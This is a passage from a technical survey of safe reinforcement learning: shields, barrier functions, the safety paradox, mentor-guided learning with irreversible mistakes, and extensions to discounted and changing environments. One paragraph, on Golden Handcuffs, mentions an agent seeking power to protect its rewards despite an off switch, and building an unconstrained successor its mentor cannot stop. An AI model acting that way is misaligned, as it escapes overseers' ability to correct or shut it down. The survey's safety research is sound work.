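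One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets low, it keeps the valve open until there are at least 4 litres, enough for three seconds of outflow. The model doesn't include the cost of heating the water, which the agent has to learn.

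A shield of this kind is safe and as permissive as possible. If an agent can stay safe in each of two sets of states, it can also stay safe in their union, so there is always one largest safe set. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the shield that allows every safe action the "most permissive shield".

### Allowing a small risk

Many tasks are impossible without some risk. If the designer allows the agent to enter an unsafe state with a small probability, actions from different safe policies can no longer always be combined safely. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two choices in each of two states and a risk limit of 0.3. Three of the four policies meet the limit, and each of the four actions appears in at least one of them. But an agent allowed all four actions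 can also combine the two riskiest, which raises the risk to 0.36.

To avoid this, they look for a permissive strategy, which can allow several actions in each state as long as every combination of them meets the limit. Listing all combinations that break the limit can take exponentially long, so their method uses a constraint solver to find one permissive strategy at a time. The agent learns the costs of the allowed actions, and the solver then looks for another strategy that might have a lower cost. In a 625-state test where a robot had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, the first strategy already contained the optimal policy. In a 1,495-state exploration task, the best cost after seven rounds was 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9.

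Junges and colleagues also noticed that strategies that allowed many actions often let the agent reach few states. The solver can allow every action in an unreachable state at no risk, so it can easily raise the number of allowed actions by making part of the environment unreachable. They suggest counting only actions in reachable states.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states meets the limit, but the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the state it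 didn't reach. If the shield allows the fatal action in both states, an agent that takes it in both is certain to die. If the shield blocks the fatal action in one state, it interferes with a safe policy that takes it only there.

One practical response, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), is a shield that judges each action separately by comparing its risk with that of the safest action. But limiting the risk added by each action doesn't limit the total risk. In the pit example, a shield that lets each action add at most 0.1 to the risk would allow every climb, and an agent that kept climbing would eventually fall.

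Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield that adds up the risk so far. With a total limit of 0.2, it allows two climbs, which carry a combined risk of 0.19, and blocks a third, which would raise the total to 0.271. This shield is safe for an agent that doesn't choose at random, but in the coin-toss example it would allow the fatal action on both sides. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the agent does elsewhere. It always enforces the limit, but in the pit example it never allows a climb.

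Another solution is to have the agent commit to risk levels in advance. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses a risk level for each possible next state along with each action, and the shield ensures that these levels are consistent with the overall limit. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a risk of 1 to one side and 0 to the other. In the pit example, an agent with a limit of 0.1 can climb once, so it reaches the ridge with probability 0.9. The method guarantees safety and nearly optimal reward.

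### Barrier functions for continuous states

When states are continuous, a designer can describe a safe set by a formula instead of a list. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, define a control barrier function for deterministic environments. It assigns a number h(s) to each state so that

- h is negative in every unsafe state, and
- wherever h(s) ≥ 0, some action leads to a state s′ with h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(s), for a fixed α between 0 and 1.

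The states with h(s) ≥ 0 then form a set in which the agent can stay forever. A filter has to check h only one step ahead. A smaller α makes the agent approach the boundary more gradually.

For the car near the cliff, one barrier function is

h = distance − 1 − speed·(speed − 1)/2,

which is the number of squares to spare if the car brakes at once. At distance 10 and speed 3, h is 6.

| Action | Next distance and speed | Next h | Allowed with α = 1 | Allowed with α = 0.1 |
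|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 8, 2 | 6 | yes | yes |
| hold speed | 7, 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| accelerate | 6, 4 | −1 | no | no |

Finding such a formula for a complicated robot is hard. Tan and colleagues show that an agent can learn one as an ordinary value function, from a reward of 1 per step until an accident ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100, while a state at most ten steps from an unavoidable accident has a value of no more than 9.6. The learned values can therefore be wrong by up to about 45 and still separate the two kinds of state.

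In practice, greater accuracy came with less coverage. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a plain network met the barrier conditions in 48% of states and counted 77% of states as safe. A version with bounded output met the conditions in 75% but counted only 48% as safe. The two agents scored almost the same on the task, 493 and 500, so a good score doesn't show that an agent has learned the boundary correctly.

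### The safety paradox

Learning the boundary from experience becomes harder as the agent gets safer, because it has fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026). They study a function F(s) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until a policy's first violation. F is close to 1 just before a violation and 0 if the policy never has one.

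Suppose a learner estimates F(s) from K runs. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ.

A second theorem gives conditions under which a safer policy has a larger σ. The safer policy's accidents come later, so μ is also larger and the error bound rises.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves one square at a time along a line, towards an unsafe state or away from it. The figures below are for an agent ten squares away, with γ = 0.97 and 100 runs. (The paper's formula for the variance has the square of the distance where the distance itself belongs; these figures use the corrected version.)

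| Chance of moving closer | Mean steps to accident | Standard deviation | Error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 520% | 5% |

As the policy gets safer, the error grows by a factor of about 8, while the bound grows by a factor of about 300. The theory also covers only states from which the policy is sure to have an accident eventually, so it doesn't apply to policies that may avoid accidents altogether. The proof of the second theorem has a gap too, because it changes the policy one state at a time and treats the variance elsewhere as fixed, although runs from other states can pass through the changed state.

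The remedy is to train a second policy to find violations while staying similar to the main one. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the new data, without increasing the total. The learner then reweights this data to match what the main policy would have encountered.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in 14 Safety Gymnasium environments. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the data in nearly every environment. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold in most environments. The table gives averages over five runs for four of them.

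| Environment | Violations per episode, one policy | With the second policy | Reward, one policy | With the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

The violations in the table are those of the main policy. Averaged over all 14 environments, the method had the fewest violations of the nine algorithms tested and nearly the highest reward. The learner treats an action as safe if its estimated value of F is below a threshold. Lowering this threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 cut violations from 1% of a standard unconstrained algorithm's to almost none, but it also cut reward from 96% of that algorithm's to 88%.

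The second policy is meant to cause accidents, so Yang and colleagues intend the method only for simulators. But a filter that prevents every accident during training also keeps the agent from getting the data that would show where the filter is too cautious. For learning in the real world, Yang and colleagues suggest methods that allow violations only in a model of the environment.

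## Asking a mentor for help when mistakes are irreversible

A filter needs a model of where actions lead, and for many tasks nobody can write one. A person or trusted program may still be able to do the task safely and can then serve as a mentor, a supervisor who, when asked, shows the action it would take in the current state. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that could otherwise only guess needs to ask a mentor who knows the way just once. In general, the agent has to ask before any action that might be irreversible, but rarely enough that it eventually acts almost entirely on its own.

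### Delegating when hypotheses disagree

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for finite MDPs that may contain traps. The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how the mentor behaves. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor. If it delegates, it sees which action the mentor took and which state followed.

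The mentor must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take some optimal action with probability greater than ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and adopt an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, check that the mentor might take the same action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
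3. Update the beliefs, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

The check works because the mentor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the real mentor might take any action that passes the check.

Suppose the agent in the pit example starts with two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, every climb succeeds, and the mentor climbs on 10% of its visits to the field. In the second, one climb in ten ends in the pit, and the mentor never climbs. The agent delegates to the mentor whenever it wants to climb. A single climb by the mentor proves that the slope is safe. If the mentor instead goes back 28 times in a row, the probability that the slope is safe falls just below 0.05. With η = 0.05, the agent then drops the safe hypothesis and never climbs. If the slope is in fact safe, the agent makes this mistake about 5% of the time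 and never finds out.

Kosoy measures regret as the shortfall in discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is at most a constant times

[ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4),

where τ reflects the cost of a recoverable mistake, much as the bias span H does. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). In Heaven or Hell with two hypotheses and a mentor that is nearly always right (ε = 0.9), one delegation settles the matter. The bound, ignoring its constant, falls below 0.1 only when the agent's horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 2.8 million steps.

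The bound includes the number of hypotheses, N, as N^(3/2), but not the number of states. If the agent knew only that its environment was deterministic, with four states and two actions, it would have to consider 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sets of transitions, and N^(3/2) would be about 17 million. Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states and actions to future work.

Help can also take the form of a rollout, which is a record of what happens when a given policy runs. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the learner request rollouts of policies it specifies. The helper needs only a way to run the policy, not skill at the task. Their algorithm has regret of order √T in a large class of multichain MDPs and requests only about log T steps of rollouts. However, in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025),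 Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell point out that the regret bound also depends on a parameter that roughly measures how bad a single action can be, which makes the bound linear in T in the worst case.

### Comparing two separate runs

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (final version 2026), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell aimed to cover every multichain MDP, including those with infinitely many states. States are points in n-dimensional space, there are finitely many actions, and the mentor follows a fixed deterministic policy that need not be optimal. The agent never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.

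Regret compares two independent runs from the same starting distribution, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

regret = E[ mentor's total reward in its own run ] − E[ agent's total reward in its own run ].

Suppose the mentor in the pit example walks between home and the field, while the agent climbs at its first opportunity and falls. Over a million steps, the mentor earns a reward of about 50,000 and the agent earns 0.1, so the regret in these runs is about 50,000. If we only compared the agent's actions with what the mentor would do in the same states, we would count no loss after the fall, because no action in the pit leads to any reward.

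### What similar states have in common

With infinitely many states, the agent will almost never see the same one twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to others nearby. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some L and every pair of states s and s′,

‖ P(· | s, m(s)) − P(· | s, m(s′)) ‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next states. Both actions are taken in s, so if s and s′ are close, an agent that does in s what the mentor would do in s′ gets nearly the same result as if it had done what the mentor would do in s. This plays a similar role to Roderick and colleagues' analogies, but nobody has to list which situations correspond.

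Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description recording only size would violate local generalization, and a better description would need to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description itself, but it needs to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in this model, even if the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

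The assumption doesn't restrict finite MDPs. If distinct states are at least 1 apart, it always holds with L = 1, because total variation never exceeds 1. But the assumption then gives the agent no information about states it hasn't asked about.

### When the agent asks

The agent runs a learner that predicts the mentor's action, and keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it asked for help, with the mentor's action in each. At each step, the agent takes the predicted action if the list contains a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor took that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and action to the list.

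Suppose ε is 1 metre and the mentor has braked 30 metres from a junction. At 30.4 metres, the agent can brake without asking. If the learner predicts "accelerate" there, the agent has to ask, unless the mentor has accelerated at a similar distance. The agent can act without asking only if the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby state.

The agent also asks the mentor at random now and then, even in familiar states, because otherwise it might never find out that it was wrong.

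### From few mistakes to low regret

The proof uses three reductions, each turning an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

Suppose a learner predicts the mentor's action at every step, then sees the correct answer, and makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor with probability k/T at each step and trains the learner only on those answers. The expected number of wrong predictions over all T steps is T/k times the expected number on the sampled steps, so it is at most (T/k)·R(k).

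The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states. If the agent takes a wrong action without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within distance ε, so local generalization limits the harm from that action to Lε. The total harm is at most Lε·(T/k)·R(k). The agent has to ask more often, but the number of wrong predictions and the number of regions of size ε that its states cover limit the extra questions.

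Here "harm" can be any increase in the chance of an irreparable error, as long as that chance satisfies local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) studied this problem earlier, without ordinary rewards, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, maximising the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The total harm has to shrink to zero as T grows, since the average could be near zero even if disaster were likely. The agent ensures this by choosing a smaller ε for longer runs.

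The third reduction, to MDPs, doesn't change the algorithm. It adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, which splits the regret into two parts:

- state-based regret, the mentor's reward in its own run minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits;
- action-based regret, what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent's own actions earn there.

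For the agent that falls into the pit, action-based regret is zero because climbing and going back both give zero reward at that step, so the whole loss of 50,000 is state-based. The proof bounds such losses by adding up how much each wrong action can shift the distribution of the next state. If these shifts total 0.001, the agent's and the mentor's state distributions never differ by more than 0.001, and the state-based regret over a million steps is at most 1,000. This holds however bad the worst state is and however long the agent stays there, so the proof doesn't rely on the diameter.

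Multiplying these factors gives an upper bound of T·Lε·(T/k)·R(k) on the state-based regret. The action-based regret is at most the number of wrong predictions, which is much smaller.

### The theorem and its conditions

Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Expected regret is then of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions grows with the same power of T, provided the agent's states stay within a bounded region. Regret and questions per step both tend to zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that satisfies one of two conditions.

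One option is a class with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Transitions must then also be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of next states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. The other option is a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, in which case the term 1/σ disappears.

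Smoothness matters, for example, when a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. The class of such mentors has VC dimension 1, because none of them brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep placing the obstacle halfway between the farthest distance at which the mentor is known to brake and the nearest at which the mentor is known not to. Smooth transitions are too random to allow such precise placement, but they also rule out deterministic motion in a continuous space, where the next state is a single point.

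In a finite MDP with two actions and no information about the mentor, the Littlestone dimension equals the number of states, because the mentor's answer in one state doesn't help predict the answer in any other. The bound therefore depends on the number of states unless the mentor's policy has a simpler pattern.

The exponent of T determines how soon the guarantee becomes useful. The figures below are for L = d = 1 under the Littlestone condition, with the remaining constants ignored.

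| | n = 1 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Regret bound for a million steps | 32,000 | 316,000 |
| Steps until the bound is 0.1 per step | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| Steps until the bound is 0.01 per step | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |

For n = 1 and a million steps, ε is 0.001 and the agent asks the mentor at random about 32,000 times. The learner makes at most 32 wrong predictions, each of which shifts the next state's distribution by at most 0.001. The shifts total at most 0.032, and multiplying this bound by a million steps gives 32,000.

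With n = 5, the agent asks at random on almost a third of the steps in a million-step run. Making the per-step bound ten times smaller requires a run 10¹² times longer, compared with 10⁴ times longer for n = 1. With n = 72, as for the car in Oh and colleagues' Goal task, the per-step bound would reach 0.1 after 10¹⁴⁶ steps.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and it also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation and is an open problem. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

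### Pessimism about what has never happened

Some Bayesian work drops the assumption that states repeat or resemble one another. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow the environment to depend on the entire history. The agent has a countable set of world-models, one of which is true, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

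Suppose three models have probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new scheme is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while the familiar routine is worth 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and tries the scheme. Raising β to 0.98 makes it consider all three and keep to the routine.

To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then computes the value of following the mentor in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. With probability 1, the agent's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the chance of asking tends to zero.

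The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise within given limits on time and memory, whether or not the designer has thought of it. For each such E, the agent's set includes a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so experience can't make this model less probable relative to the true environment. If the agent still counts the model among its top models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used a model that gives maximum reward after an untried action to show that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, whereas the zero-reward model gives this agent a reason to avoid E.

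The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is how probable the doomed copy is relative to the true environment. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, limiting this bound to 5% or less requires β of at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the agent could then start with a much larger w.

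### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shows how an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward can be similarly cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it avoids novel schemes because it believes it could lose far more than it could gain.

Suppose L = 999 and a new scheme has a 99.9% chance of earning the maximum reward of 1 per step forever and a 0.1% chance of earning −999 per step instead. Its expected value per step is 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, so a familiar routine worth 0.6 is better. If even the best available policy has a value of −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor for that step. A 0.2% chance of earning −999 per step forever is enough to bring the best policy down to that threshold.

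The agent also hands control to mentors at random times so that it can learn from what they do. At step t, if no mentor is in control, the agent picks one at random with probability t^(−1/3) and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under mentor control from these random handovers tends to zero slowly. With γ = 0.99, it is about 70% around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step 10¹².

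The expected number of handovers for safety over the agent's whole life is at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), which is about 7 million for L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such rate. With the same numbers and one mentor, the explicit bound behind this result is vacuous for about the first 2 × 10²⁵ steps.

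The safety result depends on how short a program can recognise an event. "The agent has just climbed" needs only a short one. The agent has the same kind of prior as AIXI, weighted towards environments with short programs, so it gives real weight to those in which the first climb brings −L for ever. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on E, then the agent never causes E until a mentor has. Each extra bit doubles the required L and with it the bound on safety handovers. For K = 50, even if C were 0, L would have to be about 10¹⁵.

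The agent may need more than one precedent before it can cause E. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the theorem implies that the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences of E to mentors. This protects against repeating a mentor's one-time accident, but it also delays the agent's use of E when E is harmless.

Nobody can run this agent exactly, since its prior is incomputable. It plans as if it would never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a similar agent, which plans as if its off switch did nothing, may still seek power to protect its rewards. They expect their agent to be more robust because it hands control to a mentor when its own predicted value is low, and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down. But they warn that the agent might build a successor without this constraint, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

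### A safe mentor, in time

None of these methods can make an agent safe if its mentor is unsafe. If the mentor in the pit example climbs at every opportunity, an agent that copies it has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure but still ends up in the pit. Kosoy excludes such a mentor by assumption, while the Bayesian results guarantee only that the agent won't be the first to cause the disaster.

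Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor only has to know one safe thing to do, whereas a supervisor who watches an agent and intervenes has to recognise dangerous plans, including ones too complicated for a person to understand. People may never stumble into a disaster too complicated for them to recognise. But the mentor has to know a safe action even in situations that the agent or another mentor has created, and Ebtekar and Cohen say this requirement needs study.

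The models also assume that the answer arrives before anything else happens. A car six squares from the cliff at speed 4 will go over whatever the mentor says. Plaut and colleagues' agent has some protection, because it asks before taking an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar state. If the mentor never drives that fast near the edge, the agent is unlikely to do so either. But their rule doesn't allow for the seconds a person takes to answer, and someone has to be on call throughout, because the agent can reach an unfamiliar state at any step.

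An agent can wait until after a mistake to ask for help if someone else can undo the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) considers robots that get stuck in states they can't leave on their own, such as when an arm pushes an object out of its reach. The robot learns to avoid these states and asks for help after entering one. This works because a person can put the object back, but it wouldn't work for damage that a person can't undo, such as a crash.

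### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. Their agent never sees a reward, so if the mentor always takes a ten-step path when a safe two-step path exists, the agent cannot learn that the shorter path is better.

The Bayesian guarantees are also relative to the mentor, but they set only a minimum for the agent's performance. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, earning 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It can improve on the mentor here because both actions are familiar. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent may never reach an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has, because that outcome would be unprecedented. More adventurous mentors would help if someone could verify that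 they were safe.

These guarantees also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. Like asymptotic optimality, they therefore don't protect against falling into the pit, and the separate safety theorems must provide that protection.

Kosoy's bound is not subject to the limit at all, because it compares the agent with an optimal policy. If there are ten slot machines and the mentor picks among them at random, an agent that always delegated would do no better than average. Kosoy's agent uses the mentor only to learn which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best, so its regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The result requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and a mentor who takes an optimal action at least occasionally.

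Maillard and colleagues' learner isn't limited by its helper's skill either, since it chooses which policies to see. But someone has to be able to run a policy that may end in disaster without risking the learner, for instance by sending a spare robot up the slope.

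## Extending the results to other reinforcement learning settings

Most of the results so far assume a finite, fixed environment whose current state the agent can observe. The penalty for unsafe states also assumes that every run ends. Practical tasks often violate at least one of these assumptions, and some results extend to such tasks much better than others.

### Discounted rewards

Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest extending the Minmax penalty to discounted tasks by converting them into undiscounted tasks that end, but they don't work out the result. As before, the converted task stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. If stopping counts as a safe ending, every policy is proper and a run lasts at most 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The termination diameter is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), and the argument behind the original penalty shows that any penalty larger than

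(R_MAX − R_MIN) / (C·(1 − γ))

is enough, provided R_MIN ≤ 0 ≤ R_MAX. With γ = 0.99, C = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200.

The value of C must come from the process with random stopping. In the pit example, with a reward of 1 on the ridge and 0.1 at home, the agent can climb at every opportunity or never climb. Before random stopping was added, the agent had to climb to finish. Now the process can stop without a climb, so a penalty can keep the agent off the slope altogether.

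| γ | C | Penalty from the formula | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −27 | −6.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | −118 | −3.0 |

The formula always gives a large enough penalty, but it gets less accurate as γ rises. A patient agent loses more future reward when it falls, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The formula does not account for this loss, and it allows for the possibility that the riskier policy earns the maximum reward at every step of a longer run.

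Discounting also changes what "safe" means. An accident t steps from now has weight γ^t, so the safest policy has the smallest discounted chance of an accident, and postponing harm counts as partly avoiding it. With γ = 0.99, an accident that is certain to happen 230 steps from now counts as slightly less harm than a 10% chance of one immediately. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted chance allows up to a 2.7% chance of an accident in the first 100 steps, and it allows an accident at step 459 to be certain.

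This problem can't be removed entirely. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) cites a proof that discounted rewards can't represent safety requirements exactly, but shows that they can approximate these requirements to any desired accuracy. Here, a better approximation requires moving γ closer to 1. At γ = 0.9999, a fall that is certain to happen 230 steps from now has a weight of 0.98, but the penalty sufficient for C = 0.5 rises from 200 to 20,000. The later accidents can happen, the closer γ must be to 1.

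### Harm that doesn't end the run

The penalty theorem covers only unsafe states that are terminal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues think the approach may extend beyond this case, because termination diameter and controllability describe the whole environment, not just its terminal states.

One extension applies the penalty only the first time the agent enters an unsafe state. The state must then record whether this has already happened. The expected penalty is r times the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, so the original argument still works once the designer recalculates the termination diameter and C for the enlarged environment. However, after the first entry the agent has no further reason to avoid unsafe states.

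Applying the penalty at every unsafe step solves this but changes the goal to minimising the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose one route crosses a puddle, which takes one step, and another has a 10% chance of leaving the agent in a bog for 20 steps. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 1 and 2. An agent penalised at every unsafe step therefore prefers the puddle and gets wet every time, while one penalised only on first entry prefers the other route and stays dry 90% of the time. The designer has to decide whether it matters more to reduce the expected number of unsafe steps or the chance of entering an unsafe state at all.

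The added memory also affects learning guarantees. Once the memory records that the agent has entered an unsafe state, that record can't be cleared, so the enlarged environment has an infinite diameter D even if the original was communicating. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) studies rewards that depend on the agent's history, and applies diameters to cases where the environment and the memory together form a communicating MDP, which excludes permanent records like this one.

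### Degrees of harm

Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a different weight for each kind of harm, because breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. This can be tested with a single decision in which action A hits a baby with probability 0.01, action B breaks a vase with probability 0.5, and both otherwise reach the goal in one step. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is 0.49 and the Minmax penalty is about −2.04.

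| Penalty for the vase | Penalty for the baby | Expected penalty of A | Expected penalty of B | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −0.03 | −1.5 | A |
| −3 | −30 | −0.3 | −1.5 | A |
| −3 | −300 | −3 | −1.5 | B |

The weights set how much risk to the baby is traded for risk to the vase. Giving the baby ten times the vase's weight doesn't protect the baby here, because the vase is fifty times as likely to be harmed. For the baby to come first in every decision, the ratio of the weights has to exceed 1 divided by the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the baby's risk. This difference plays the same role as C and is just as hard to calculate in a large environment.

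The last row also shows a gap in the original theorem. Both penalties are harsher than −2.04, so the theorem implies that the optimal policy has as few accidents as possible, but that policy has an accident half the time. The theorem's wording allows unsafe states to have different penalties, but its proof assumes they are equal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect smaller weights to let the agent pass closer to hazards. In the pit example with the ten-step path, the Minmax penalty was −1,100 and the true threshold was −901. With a weight of 0.9, the penalty is −990 and the agent still takes the path. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is −550 and the agent climbs. But if each step gave a reward of −0.5 instead of −1, the threshold would be about −451, and an agent with the same −550 penalty would take the path. So the same weight can lead to different levels of risk in different tasks.

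If the designer wants to limit the risk itself, a cost budget is the better tool. Suppose the agent may fall in at most 9.5% of runs, and it falls in 9% of runs when it takes the path and 10% when it climbs. A penalty for falling makes one route or the other optimal, except at exactly −901, where the agent is indifferent. An algorithm for constrained MDPs can meet the limit exactly by choosing each route half the time. Separate budgets for vases and babies also stop the agent from trading one kind of harm for the other. But an agent that is within its budget has no incentive to reduce the risk further.

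### Environments that change

UCRL2 learns from averages over everything it has seen, so old data can mislead it when the environment changes. Jaksch and colleagues dealt with this by restarting it. Suppose the run consists of ℓ periods, with fixed transition probabilities and rewards within each. UCRL2 forgets everything and starts again at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the diameter never exceeds D, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret, measured against the best policy for each period, is at most

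65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)).

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the loss caused by changes against the loss from relearning after restarts. With five periods and T = 10⁸, there are about 1,360 restarts, and the longest stretch between restarts is about 221,000 steps. Each change can spoil only the stretch in which it happens, so the four changes waste fewer than 900,000 steps. In the other stretches, the learner incurs UCRL2's usual regret for learning from scratch. Less frequent restarts would increase the loss from changes, and more frequent restarts would increase the loss from relearning. Under this schedule, both losses grow like ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

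With S = 20, A = 10, D = 50 and δ = 0.05, the regret bound for a changing environment is below T only after about 10¹⁹ steps, compared with 3.4 × 10¹¹ steps for an environment that never changes.

The bound also says nothing about gradual change. If the chance of a successful climb drifts from 0.9 to 0.8 over a million steps, every step brings a change, so ℓ is a million and ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) equals T. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the number of changes with their total size. For each step, they take the largest change in any mean reward and the largest change in any action's transition probabilities, and add these up over the run to get V. Their regret bound is of order

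V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√A,

up to logarithmic factors. In the drifting example V is only 0.2, so V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 5,800 instead of a million. The powers of V and T are the best possible. The algorithm restarts on a schedule based on V and widens its confidence regions to allow for drift, so it needs to know in advance how much the environment will change.

Both results assume that the environment stays communicating, with a diameter of at most D. A small change can violate this assumption. If the pit has a ladder that works 1% of the time and someone takes it away, the transition probabilities in the pit change by only 0.02 in total, so V barely rises. But D goes from 113 to infinity, and neither theorem applies.

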